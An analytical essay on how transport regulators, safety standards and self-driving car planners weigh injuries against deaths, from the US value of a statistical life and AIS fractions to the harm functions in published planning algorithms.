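The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with later updates) currently sets the VSL at that amount for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has increased because prices and incomes have risen.

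Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from surveys and from choices people make, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay. The results vary a lot. In 2008 the US Department of Transportation averaged five estimates, ranging from $2.6 million to $8.5 million, and arrived at $5.8 million. It warned officials about "the essentially subjective quality of VSL".

*Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2011) sets out the injury fractions that the department's agencies still use. The table applies them to the current VSL.

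| AIS grade | Fraction of VSL | Value of preventing one | Injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21.3 |
| 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| 6 (unsurvivable) | 1.000 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

About 9.5 serious injuries therefore count as much as one death. The VSL doesn't affect this ratio, because doubling it would double every value in the table. The VSL matters when the department compares safety with money, for example when deciding whether a crash barrier is worth $5 million. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* tells analysts to check their results with VSLs from $7.9 million to $18.5 million. This check is sensible, but it doesn't test whether 9.5 is the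 right ratio.

Putting everything in dollars also lets property damage outweigh deaths. The *Crash Cost Methodology* of the FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, puts the average cost of a fatal crash at about $15.2 million and of a crash that injures nobody at about $49,000, including congestion costs. At those values, roughly 309 no-injury crashes equal one fatal crash. By contrast, a German government commission's 2017 ethical rules for automated driving put human life ahead of property, as *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recounts.

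### Where the fractions come from

The department took its injury fractions from estimates of lost QALYs by Spicer and Miller (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis of Quality Adjusted Life Years Lost*. Trottenberg and Rivkin explain that research cannot produce credible estimates of what people would pay to avoid every possible injury. The 0.105 for a serious injury means that the average person with one loses 10.5% of their remaining quality-adjusted life. Multiplying this by the VSL assumes that avoiding the loss of a tenth of one's future health is worth a tenth of what people would pay to avoid dying.

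The estimates start with ratings from 1983, when four physicians judged how each injury of grade 2 to 5 typically affects mobility, thinking, daily activities, pain, the senses and appearance in the first year, the next four years and later. Spicer and Miller then took the median quality weight for each level of impairment from published studies. They multiplied the weights across dimensions, as the GBD does for people with several conditions. Moderate limits on mobility (0.78) and moderate pain (0.85) therefore leave a person with about 66% of full health, before any allowance for losing the ability to work.

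The last step adds up these losses over time. The average crash victim had 46.8 years left to live, or 19.28 years when future years are discounted at 4%. The average person whose worst injury was grade 3 lost 2.02 discounted years, about 10.5% of the 19.28.

The published studies disagreed about the weights. For the worst level of difficulty with daily activities, the middle half of the weights ranged from 0.09 to 0.56. When Spicer and Miller used the lower and upper quartiles instead of the medians, the loss from a serious injury ranged from 7.4% to 16.6%. One death could therefore equal anywhere from 6 to 13.5 serious injuries, and using the most extreme published weights would widen that range.

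The figure for minor injuries has an even weaker basis. The physicians did not rate grade 1 injuries, so researchers later inferred the losses from how much work people missed. Missed work is a poor proxy for harms such as neck pain that lasts for years but doesn't stop people working. Because 333 minor injuries count as much as one death, such cases would barely affect an analysis.

From 1993 until the 2011 revision, a serious injury counted as 0.0575 of a death and a critical one as 0.7625. The revision could change which safety measure looked better. If the department could fund either a measure that prevents one death or one that prevents twelve serious injuries, preventing the death would look better under the 1993 fractions, which count the injuries as 0.69 deaths, but preventing the injuries would look better under the 2011 fractions, which count them as 1.26.

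The exchange rate also depends on whether the analyst includes economic costs. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, an analysis for the US vehicle-safety regulator, weighted a serious injury at 0.0536 of a death when counting only lost QALYs, and at 0.0820 with economic costs added. Adding those costs lowered the number of serious injuries equivalent to one death from about 19 to about 12. One reason is that survivors need more treatment. Medical care for a serious injury cost $66,964 on average, against $31,822 for a person who died.

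### What one average per grade hides

Spicer and Miller's estimates by body region show that injuries of the same grade can affect survivors very differently. The table converts some of these estimates into injuries per death and compares them with the department's averages.

| Injury | AIS grade | Discounted QALYs lost | Injuries per death, from this loss | Injuries per death, department's average |
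|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | 3 | 4.81 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Leg fracture or dislocation | 3 | 1.81 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| Chest, no fracture | 3 | 0.42 | 46 | 9.5 |
| Spinal cord | 4 | 13.03 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Abdomen | 5 | 0.68 | 28 | 1.7 |

Under the department's fractions, preventing the grade 5 abdominal injury is worth $8.4 million and preventing the grade 4 spinal injury is worth $3.8 million. Yet a survivor of the spinal injury loses about 19 times as many QALYs as a survivor of the abdominal injury. The low QALY loss for the abdominal injury is reasonable, because these estimates cover only survivors and analysts count deaths separately. But an engineer choosing between a seat belt that protects the abdomen and a headrest that protects the spine would get the wrong answer from the department's averages.

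The averages also depend on the mix of injuries in US crashes between 2000 and 2006. If newer cars prevent most chest injuries but few spinal ones, the average serious injury would become worse and 0.105 would be too low. The department lets analysts replace an average with a figure for a specific injury when a good study exists, which solves the problem if they know to look for one.

Some agencies average even more coarsely. Aviation accident records often classify an injury only as "serious", a category that typically starts at grade 2. The FAA therefore assigns all such injuries the simple average of the fractions for grades 2 to 5, which is 0.253. One death then equals about four serious injuries instead of 9.5. A crushed finger, which the FAA lists as a grade 2 injury, counts more than five times as much as it would under its own grade.

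The FAA also tells analysts to add up the values of all of one person's injuries, while the department usually values only the worst. Two critical injuries to the same passenger would add up to 2 × 0.593, or 1.186, so preventing both would be worth more than preventing that passenger's death.

Spicer and Miller assumed that everyone was in perfect health before the crash. They list this as a limitation because it overstates what older and sicker victims lose. The assumption also settles an ethical question, in effect, because the fractions do not value a disabled person's injury less on account of the earlier disability. Many critics of QALYs would count that as an advantage.

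### One value for every age

The department applies the same VSL to everyone, "regardless of age, location, income, or mode of travel". It doesn't adjust the figure for rules meant to protect infants or elderly passengers, though analysts must tell decision-makers who would benefit.

Valuing all deaths equally means that a year of life counts for much more when an older person dies. At $14.2 million per death, each year lost is valued at about $245,000 for a death at 25 that costs 58 years, and nearly $1.2 million for a death at 75 that costs 12. If regulators had to choose between a safety measure that would save three 75-year-olds and another that would save one 25-year-old, the VSL would favour the first by three to one, while unadjusted DALYs would favour the second by 58 years to 36. Treating all deaths equally is therefore also a value judgment, although the earlier dispute over a lower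 value for older people shows how unpopular the alternative can be.

The department's treatment of income shows even more clearly that it made a choice. Richer people will usually pay more to avoid a risk, so a consistent use of willingness to pay would protect wealthy neighbourhoods first. The department rejects this, but Trottenberg and Rivkin told analysts to raise the VSL by 0.877% for each future year because they expected incomes to rise. The department therefore adjusts the value of a life for income growth over time but not for income differences between people alive now. Both rules have reasonable grounds, such as realism about future budgets and fairness between people alive now, but neither follows from the survey and wage data behind the VSL.

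### Severity classes in car electronics

Engineers who design a car's electronics must decide how carefully to guard against each possible fault, usually long before anyone has crash data for the finished car. ISO 26262, the international standard for this work, gives them a procedure. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), it covers malfunctions, such as a motor that turns the steering wheel by itself, but not how well a system performs when nothing has failed. A separate standard, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers performance, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) reports that it recommends the same severity classes.

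Engineers rate each hazard in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E3 means 1% to 10% of operating time, and E4 means more.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. In C2, at least 90% of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid the harm, and in C3 fewer can.

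The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous design and testing. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard's table can be remembered by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals, or a zero in any category, require only ordinary quality control. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unwanted airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D and the failure of both rear lights as an example of ASIL A.

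An annex connects the severity classes to the AIS. The wording of the classes refers mainly to survival, and the annex adds a probability.

| Class | Description | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 1 or higher |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of AIS 3 or higher |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 5 or higher |

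A hazard goes into the highest class whose threshold it passes. The annex is informative, meaning its guidance is not binding. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, which describes the 2011 edition, engineers may use MAIS or the ISS instead. The 2018 edition is still current, but work on a replacement for this part began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

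The standard gives no explicit exchange rate between injuries, but its table implies one. Each exposure class is about ten times as likely as the one below, according to Electronic Design. Moving a hazard from S2 to S3 raises the total by one, the same as moving it up one exposure class. The table therefore treats an S3 outcome as roughly ten times as bad as an S2 outcome and a hundred times as bad as an S1 outcome. These ratios are approximate because each severity class covers a range of harms, but the ratio of S3 to S2 is close to the Department of Transportation's 9.5.

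Three hypothetical faults are all rated E4 and C3. A steering fault kills 12 of every 100 people in the crashes it causes. A parking fault makes the car lurch forward at low speed and crushes the legs of 70 of every 100 people it hits, an injury the FAA lists as grade 4. A braking fault gives 80 of every 100 people a grade 1 neck injury. Everyone else is unhurt in this simplified example.

| Fault | Severity class | Total | ASIL | Harm in deaths, using the US fractions |
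|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: 12 deaths | S3 | 10 | D | 12.0 |
| Parking: 70 crushed legs | S2 | 9 | C | 18.6 |
| Braking: 80 neck injuries | S1 | 8 | B | 0.2 |

The parking fault does more harm than the steering fault by the US fractions, but it gets a lower safety requirement because its victims will probably survive. The braking fault's requirement is lower still, even though the Swedish risk figures suggest that about 13 of the 80 people would have a permanent impairment. Neither the survival wording nor the 10% thresholds account for what survivors' lives will be like.

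It is harder to say how much protection against the parking fault would be lost. In the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, dropping one level allows ten times as many dangerous failures an hour, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Engineers who follow ISO 26262 read the level from a table without calculating a failure rate, so the car would not necessarily be ten times as likely to lurch, but its makers would have less demanding requirements to meet.

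In most high-speed crashes, a fault that often causes grade 4 injuries also causes some grade 5 injuries, and once these exceed 10% the hazard moves into S3. The gap matters more for crushed hands, feet and legs, which can disable people without often killing them. An engineering team can choose to treat permanent disability as S3, but the suggested thresholds give it no reason to.

Another weakness of thresholds is that a fault that kills 11 people in 100 gets the same rating, S3, as one that kills 90. Read literally, the annex would even assign S0, and so no safety level, to a fault that killed nine people in 100 and left the rest unhurt. In practice such crashes would injure many of the survivors, and no competent team would accept an S0 rating, but a program that applied the thresholds automatically might assign it.

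Driverless cars make the severity rating more important. Without a driver to take over, and with pedestrians often unable to get out of the way, most hazards are rated C3, so only severity and exposure distinguish them. Electronic Design concluded that every safety-related component of a driverless car would need ASIL D, the strictest level. The standard's table does not support this, because a hazard rated S2 can total at most 9 and ASIL D requires 10. A hazard can therefore reach ASIL D only if an engineer rates the injury S3 rather than S2.

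*STEAM & MoSAFE* describes another approach, setting a maximum crash rate for each severity class. A developer might allow one fatal crash in 500 million miles and one serious-injury crash in 20 million. Under these limits, preventing minor injuries could never make up for an extra death. Somebody still has to choose the two numbers. A car that halved serious injuries but slightly exceeded the limit on deaths would also fail, even if it did much less total harm than the cars already on the road.

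### Safer than a human driver, by which count?

The usual test for a driverless car is whether it causes less harm than a human driver. The German ethics commission made this a condition for licensing in 2017 and called it a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen, who call it positive risk balance, write that the German car industry has since used it as its guide to acceptable safety. The commission asked for "at least a diminution in harm", but this does not specify how many injuries a car must prevent to make up for a death.

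Companies that run driverless taxis must decide how to count outcomes before they can show a positive balance. Operators such as Waymo commonly use three measures: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a serious injury or worse. The first gives a bruise and a death the same weight. The third, like MAIS3+, counts a serious injury and a death equally, and it often relies on the severity grade police assign at the roadside. Airbag deployment is a proxy for the force of a crash. It avoids the need to judge injuries, but it includes crashes that hurt no one and can miss crashes in which a car hits a pedestrian without setting off its airbags.

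The conclusion can depend on the cut-off. Suppose that human drivers on certain roads cause 2,000 minor injuries, 100 serious injuries and 10 deaths, while robotaxis cause 1,000 minor injuries, 60 serious injuries and 12 deaths over the same distance. These invented figures represent true long-run rates, so the differences are not due to chance.

| Measure | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
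| Any injury or death | 2,110 | 1,072 | −49% |
| Serious injury or worse | 110 | 72 | −35% |
| Deaths | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Harm in deaths, using the US fractions | 26.5 | 21.3 | −20% |

An operator's claim that its robotaxis halve injuries and a critic's claim that they kill more people would both be true. Weighted by the US fractions, the robotaxis do less harm overall. Even if minor injuries count for nothing, they do less harm as long as one death is treated as equal to fewer than 20 serious injuries. Someone who ignores minor injuries and thinks a death is worse than 20 serious ones would keep the robotaxis off the road.

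Evidence about deaths also takes the longest to collect. Koopman and Widen give a rate of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. At the US rate, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than average. If serious injuries were 20 times as common as deaths, about 11 million miles without one would be enough. When Koopman and Widen were writing, robotaxi companies claimed between one and three million miles each. Fleets have grown much larger since, but their software is updated often, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

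Operators therefore have a good reason to report milder outcomes first, apart from any wish to look safe. Waymo researchers have also tried to predict severe outcomes from the more common mild ones. Koopman and Widen doubt that such predictions will be accurate enough, because every car in a fleet runs the same driving software. A faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes in cars that had until then been having fewer minor ones, whereas human drivers rarely all start making the same mistake at once. This seems a strong reason to count deaths separately, even while there are too few to support firm conclusions.

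Comparing automated cars with human drivers also requires choosing which roads and drivers to count. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a robotaxi that avoids dangerous roads could beat the state average without driving especially well. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the target becomes stricter if humans have fewer accidents in the limited conditions where the automated car operates. Whether to include drunk drivers in the human average is a policy choice, and including them makes the target easier to meet.

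New cars also have safety equipment that older cars lack. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. Their cars were still said to be much safer than the average US car, which had fewer active safety features. Anyone comparing the two would have attributed the benefits of the other equipment to the automation.

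Even a fair comparison of total deaths may not satisfy people. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who imagined automated vehicles that save 1,000 car occupants but kill 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 900, but the pedestrians never agreed to the exchange. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk than before. Koopman and Widen likewise regard positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient.

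This rule protects pedestrians from being put in more danger to make other people safer, but in Goodall's example, a regulator who applied it strictly would forgo saving 900 people if the makers could not fix the problem. The rule's outcome also depends on how finely the regulator divides people into groups. Car occupants, cyclists and pedestrians might all be safer on average while children near school buses are in more danger. With enough small groups, almost any new technology will make at least one of them worse off.

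## How do self-driving planners turn injury into a cost?

A self-driving car's planning software has to score injuries before they happen, many times on every trip, whereas regulators can wait for a year of crash records before comparing a fleet's deaths and injuries with those of human drivers. Geisslinger and colleagues published the formulas and code of their planner, so readers can trace how the injuries it predicts in a crash affect its choice of path.

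### From a path to a harm score

Their planner runs in a loop:

1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and calculates the risk that each one would impose on every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the program considers only the highest level that has any paths in it.
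3. It gives each of these paths a cost for risk, discomfort and slow progress.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and then starts again.

If no path is fully valid, the program ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk. The limit in step 2 can settle a decision before any weighing begins. For example, a car behind a cyclist will stay there if overtaking would exceed the limit, even if the passengers are late. Geisslinger and colleagues left the value of the limit open. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a follow-up by members of the group, compares automated cars with other kinds of transport to suggest a figure, and reports that lower limits can reduce risk in simulations.

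The risk to each person is the probability of a collision times its harm, H, which runs from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the spread of its predictions gives the probability. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is

Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

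where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed at which the two come together, and the mass fraction gives the lighter one more of the change. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s.

An injury risk function then converts the speed change into harm. This is a fitted curve that gives the probability of an injury of a stated severity from crash conditions, here the probability of a MAIS3+ outcome:

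H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ come from crash data, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The curve is S-shaped, so harm is close to 0 at low speeds, climbs steeply and then flattens near 1. There are separate curves for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

### What the harm curve assumes

Geisslinger and colleagues decline to rank death against lifelong injury, arguing that faster impacts do more harm however the two are ranked. This is right for one person in one kind of crash, because the curve rates a 50 km/h impact as more harmful than a 30 km/h impact without any exchange rate between death and injury. But the planner also compares different people in different kinds of crash, and those comparisons require an exchange rate.

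Suppose a car must swerve towards either another driver or a pedestrian, with the same probability of a collision each way. In a collision, the driver would have a 50% chance of a serious injury, nearly always a fracture that heals. The pedestrian would have a 30% chance of a serious injury and a 15% chance of dying. Adding the chances of serious injury and death gives harm scores of 0.50 for the driver and 0.45 for the pedestrian, so the planner swerves towards the pedestrian. The US Department of Transportation counts a serious injury as 0.105 of a death. By that measure, the driver's expected harm is about 0.05 deaths and the pedestrian's is about 0.18, so the planner has swerved towards the greater harm.

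Because the curve is flat at the top, the harm score can also understate the added danger of a faster impact. If a faster impact raised the chance of a MAIS3+ outcome from 96% to 98% but doubled the chance of death from 30% to 60%, the score would rise by only 2%.

Minor and moderate injuries, such as the neck injuries in the Swedish insurance claims, add nothing to H. The planner still avoids bumping into people, because even a gentle collision has a small chance of causing serious injury and therefore a small cost. Geisslinger and colleagues also deliberately left out property damage, age, sex and quality of life.

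The data behind the curve come from the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government sample of police reports. They are harder to assess because police reports usually record injuries as KABCO grades, and Geisslinger and colleagues do not explain how they obtained MAIS values from them. The code's public page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, credits Tobias Geissenberger's bachelor's thesis on harm prediction, which may contain the method.

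If they used a conversion table, the curve probably blurs the differences between types of crash, as such tables usually do. If they instead counted everyone in police classes K and A as MAIS3+, H is the probability of an injury that an officer at the roadside judged to be serious.

### Combining different people's risks

Once every person has a risk, the planner combines them:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

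Each w is a weight, and the four terms represent different ideas of fairness:

- **Total risk (J_B)** is the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality (J_E)** is the average gap in risk between every pair of road users.
- **Worst-off (J_M)** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ.
- **Responsibility (J_R)** reduces the cost of a risk to people who helped to create it, for example by breaking traffic rules.

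In their tests, Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights, but the influence of the worst-off term still depends on γ. Suppose the worst injury on a path has a harm of 0.5 and a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, so the risk to that person is 0.0005. If γ is 1, the worst-off term is 0.5, a thousand times as large as the risk. If γ is 10, the term is about 0.001, similar in size to the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues specify only that γ is at least 1. The choice of γ affects which harms matter, as does the discount factor in the sedation program, although both look like technical settings.

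Equal weights have a stranger effect on the equality term. Suppose a planner is choosing between two paths. A cyclist's risk is 0.004 on both paths, while a passenger's risk is 0.001 on one and 0.003 on the other.

| | Passenger's risk 0.001 | Passenger's risk 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |
| Gap between the two people | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.0055 | 0.0045 |

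If the paths are otherwise alike, the planner chooses the one more dangerous for the passenger, even though the cyclist gains nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down. With equal weights, raising the lowest risk in any scene lowers the equality term by twice as much as it raises the average, until that risk reaches the next lowest. A planner may rarely face two paths that differ only in this way, and a larger weight on total risk would remove the problem.

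The formula for the average divides everyone's risk by the number of road users, but the printed formula for the responsibility term does not. With four road users, the average includes a quarter of a jaywalker's risk. If the jaywalker is half responsible, the responsibility term subtracts half of that risk, so the two terms together would fall as the jaywalker's danger rose. Geisslinger and colleagues say they chose the weight to prevent this, so the missing division is probably a slip in the paper, but a programmer copying the formula would still have to notice it.

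### The test on 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenes came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner used the risk terms above, the "selfish" one minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" one ignored risk. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. In the public code, users can switch between the three planners by changing one setting.

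Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both planners that considered risk put everyone in less danger than the standard planner did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one greatly reduced the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while slightly increasing the risk to the car itself. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because a collision would hurt them more.

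The simulated crashes gave weaker support because total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the similarity to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, which is plausible.

The test also scored every planner with the harm curve that the ethical planner was minimising. A lower score therefore shows that the optimiser worked, but not whether the planner would prevent more deaths or only more serious injuries. According to *Autonomous driving*, the Technical University of Munich's press release about the planner, road tests would follow.

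### Five levels of severity

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, assigned explicit costs to different injury severities. Their steering system is for a car that cannot avoid a crash. The car brakes and can either stay on course and hit a rigid barrier or steer into a group of pedestrians.

The system assigns costs of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 to its five severity levels. Each cost is the square of the level number's factorial, so the cost at level 4 is (4 × 3 × 2 × 1)² = 576. One person at level 5 therefore counts as much as 25 people at level 4 or 400 at level 3. Pickering and Burnham chose this formula to make the system avoid severe crashes, and did not derive the ratios from a survey or injury data.

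A crash that falls between two levels belongs partly to each. In the main example, a car with two occupants slows from 20 m/s to 17.32 m/s before hitting anything. The table gives costs recalculated from the published shares.

| Option | Share in level 3 | Share in level 4 | Cost per person | Cost for two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the barrier | 0.2946 | 0.7054 | 416.9 | 833.8 |
| Hit two pedestrians | 0.6255 | 0.3745 | 238.2 | 476.4 |

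Pickering and Burnham give the same figure for the pedestrians but only 390.2 for the barrier, so they conclude that the car should hit the barrier. Swapping the two shares produces their number: 2 × (0.7054 × 36 + 0.2946 × 576) = 390.2. With the shares in the right order, the barrier's figure is far higher than the pedestrians', and the system steers into the pedestrians. It would also steer into three pedestrians, whose figure is 714.7, and would choose the barrier only if there were four or more.

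The slip affects the barrier costs at 20 m/s but not those at lower speeds. At 16 m/s, however, their description contradicts their table. They write that the car would hit the barrier rather than two pedestrians, but hitting the pedestrians has the lower cost, at 26.8 against 38.0 for the barrier. Even an error that reverses a life-and-death choice is easy to miss, because the units have no meaning outside the system and a cost of 390 looks as reasonable as one of 834.

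Even when the arithmetic is correct, the result depends on how the system compares injuries to people inside and outside the car. It grades a pedestrian's injury by impact speed and an occupant's by how far the front of the car crumples. Pickering and Burnham matched the two scales so that level 3 corresponds to an impact at about 15.6 m/s for a pedestrian and about 0.58 metres of crumpling for an occupant, which roughly uses up the crumple zone.

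As a result, a crash at 17.32 m/s has a 75% higher cost for each occupant than for each pedestrian. Yet Pickering and Burnham cite British data in which half of the pedestrians hit at over 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) died and the other half were severely injured. The sample is small (108 crashes), but they give no matching death rate for occupants. Their alignment of the scales is an engineering judgment that affects whom the car hits as much as the cost formula does.

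### Separating severity from priority

A single cost combines how badly a crash would injure someone with how much the car should do to protect that person. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) separates the two in its Ethical Valence Theory. Under this theory, everyone near the car has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it for the car to protect them. The theory applies only when every available action would break a basic duty, such as keeping people out of danger.

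A "moral profile" then combines claims and valences. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe.

A risk counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds a threshold, typically the one that gives a 10% chance of a MAIS3+ injury. The threshold is 7.78 m/s for people in a frontal crash and 6.94 m/s for pedestrians. The pedestrian figure is based on an Injury Severity Score above 9.

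In the worked example, a car can hit another car, a child on foot or a wall. The child has the highest valence and the car's own passengers have the lowest.

| Car's initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At 15 m/s, the harm is severe whichever option the car chooses. The altruistic profile therefore switches from protecting the child to protecting the passengers, while the egoistic profile does the reverse. Both profiles behave as their names suggest when the stakes are low, but not when someone could die.

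The reversal is also abrupt. In the example, the speed change is almost the same whether the car hits the child or the wall. The altruistic car would hit the wall if that change were 7.7 m/s, but the child if it were 7.8 m/s. The passengers' danger is barely greater at the higher speed change, yet it goes from having no weight against the child's to overriding it completely. Evans and colleagues present the profiles as illustrations and say that many compromises between them are possible. But a profile in which priority changed gradually would need an exchange rate between the passengers' danger and the child's, and using thresholds avoids having to state one.

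The theory makes disagreements easier to locate because the valences, which rank people, are separate from the injury estimates. A designer can change the valences to reflect a different ranking, or update the injury estimates with better crash data, without altering the other. In Pickering and Burnham's system, which values everyone equally, a designer who wanted to give pedestrians priority would have to change the cost that also describes their injuries.

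### Planners that measure only the physics

Some planners score the force of a collision without estimating injury. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) defines severity as the speed at which the car and another road user come together, multiplied by the car's share of their combined mass. The planner multiplies severity by the probability of a collision and discards any plan for which the result exceeds a fixed limit. It gives less weight to collisions later in the plan.

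The mass fraction makes the index a measure of how much the other road user's speed changes, so the index isn't free of value judgments, even though it contains only mass, speed and angle. The table shows the index for a 1,500 kg car in three collisions at 20 m/s.

| The car hits | Severity index | Speed change for the car's own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| A 75 kg pedestrian | 19.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
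| Another 1,500 kg car | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| A 15,000 kg truck | 1.8 m/s | 18.2 m/s |

A head-on crash with a truck gets the lowest score, although it could easily kill the people in the car. Mustafa and colleagues point out that the index also ignores how vulnerable each road user is. They suggest scaling it from 0 to 1 once the car's sensors can tell a pedestrian from a vehicle.

A test by de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* shows that vulnerability can change the decision. They defined harm as a person's change in speed times a vulnerability factor. They then compared three ways to choose a path when a crash was unavoidable: minimising total harm, sharing harm more equally, and protecting the worst-off. They based the factor on curves of the risk of death. These curves showed almost no difference between people at the low speeds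 in the simulation, so they set the factor to 1 for everyone.

All three methods hit a pedestrian, at 3.1 to 4.5 m/s. Under the method that minimised total harm, this collision scored 4.96, while the lowest-scoring collision with an oncoming car scored 10.36. Harm to the pedestrian made up nearly four-fifths of the 4.96. That method would have hit the car instead if pedestrians had a vulnerability factor of at least 2.4 and car occupants kept a factor of 1. A factor that high is quite plausible for someone with no seat belt, airbag or bodywork. De Moura and colleagues suggest using the probability of serious injury instead, which would separate the two groups at lower speeds.

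### Learned planners

Many newer planners learn to drive from rewards, so nobody writes a cost for each path. Li and Okhrin kept the Munich harm curve and three of its risk terms, leaving out responsibility, but used them to limit risk. Their program maximises its driving reward while keeping expected risk below a level the designers choose. During training, a penalty weight on risk rises automatically when the car exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. Training therefore determines how much speed and progress the car gives up to stay within the limit. Once the car is below the limit, the weight can fall towards zero, and reducing risk further then adds almost nothing to its training score.

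Li and Okhrin treated all road users equally, though they note that extra weights could give pedestrians and cyclists more protection. They also found that dangerous moments were too rare in training for the program to learn much from them, so they replayed those moments more often. A program's behaviour can therefore depend on how often a harm appears in training as well as on the penalty for it.

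*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retrained three learned planners with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and let each keep driving after such a collision. One planner, with an expert-designed reward for smooth driving, became aggressive and largely disregarded both vehicles and people. Another, VLM-RL, takes its goal from a written description, which was about car accidents. It hit more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than the other two planners did, about 608 over the course of training. The wording of its goal determined which harms counted, much as a short description determined the disability weight for paralysis.

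The researchers' own planner protected vulnerable road users best without a penalty, which suggests a system can learn some caution from a general understanding of traffic scenes. This doesn't justify leaving the penalty out, since even this planner crashed into another vehicle in 23% of its last hundred drives.

Other recent work does not grade injuries in its main results. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward that accounts for risk cut the share of simulated drives with a collision from about 62% to 39% in the densest traffic. It also made the car leave the road slightly more often in dense traffic, raising the rate to 12.8%, so its designers in effect accepted slightly more road departures in exchange for fewer collisions.

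Tolksdorf (2026) instead designed a car to avoid the most frequent kinds of collision with pedestrians. This is a sensible way to prevent many crashes, but it weights collisions by how often they happen, so a common type that mostly bruises people can get more attention than a rare type that usually kills them.

### What is public about cars on the road

Much less is public about the harm terms in vehicles that already carry passengers, though Waymo has published detailed injury risk functions. *An omni directional model of injury risk* estimates a car occupant's chance of a MAIS3+ or MAIS5+ injury in a crash, using US crash investigations from 2001 to 2019. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians* estimates pedestrians' injury risk at four thresholds, from AIS2+ to AIS5+, using German crashes from 1999 to 2021.

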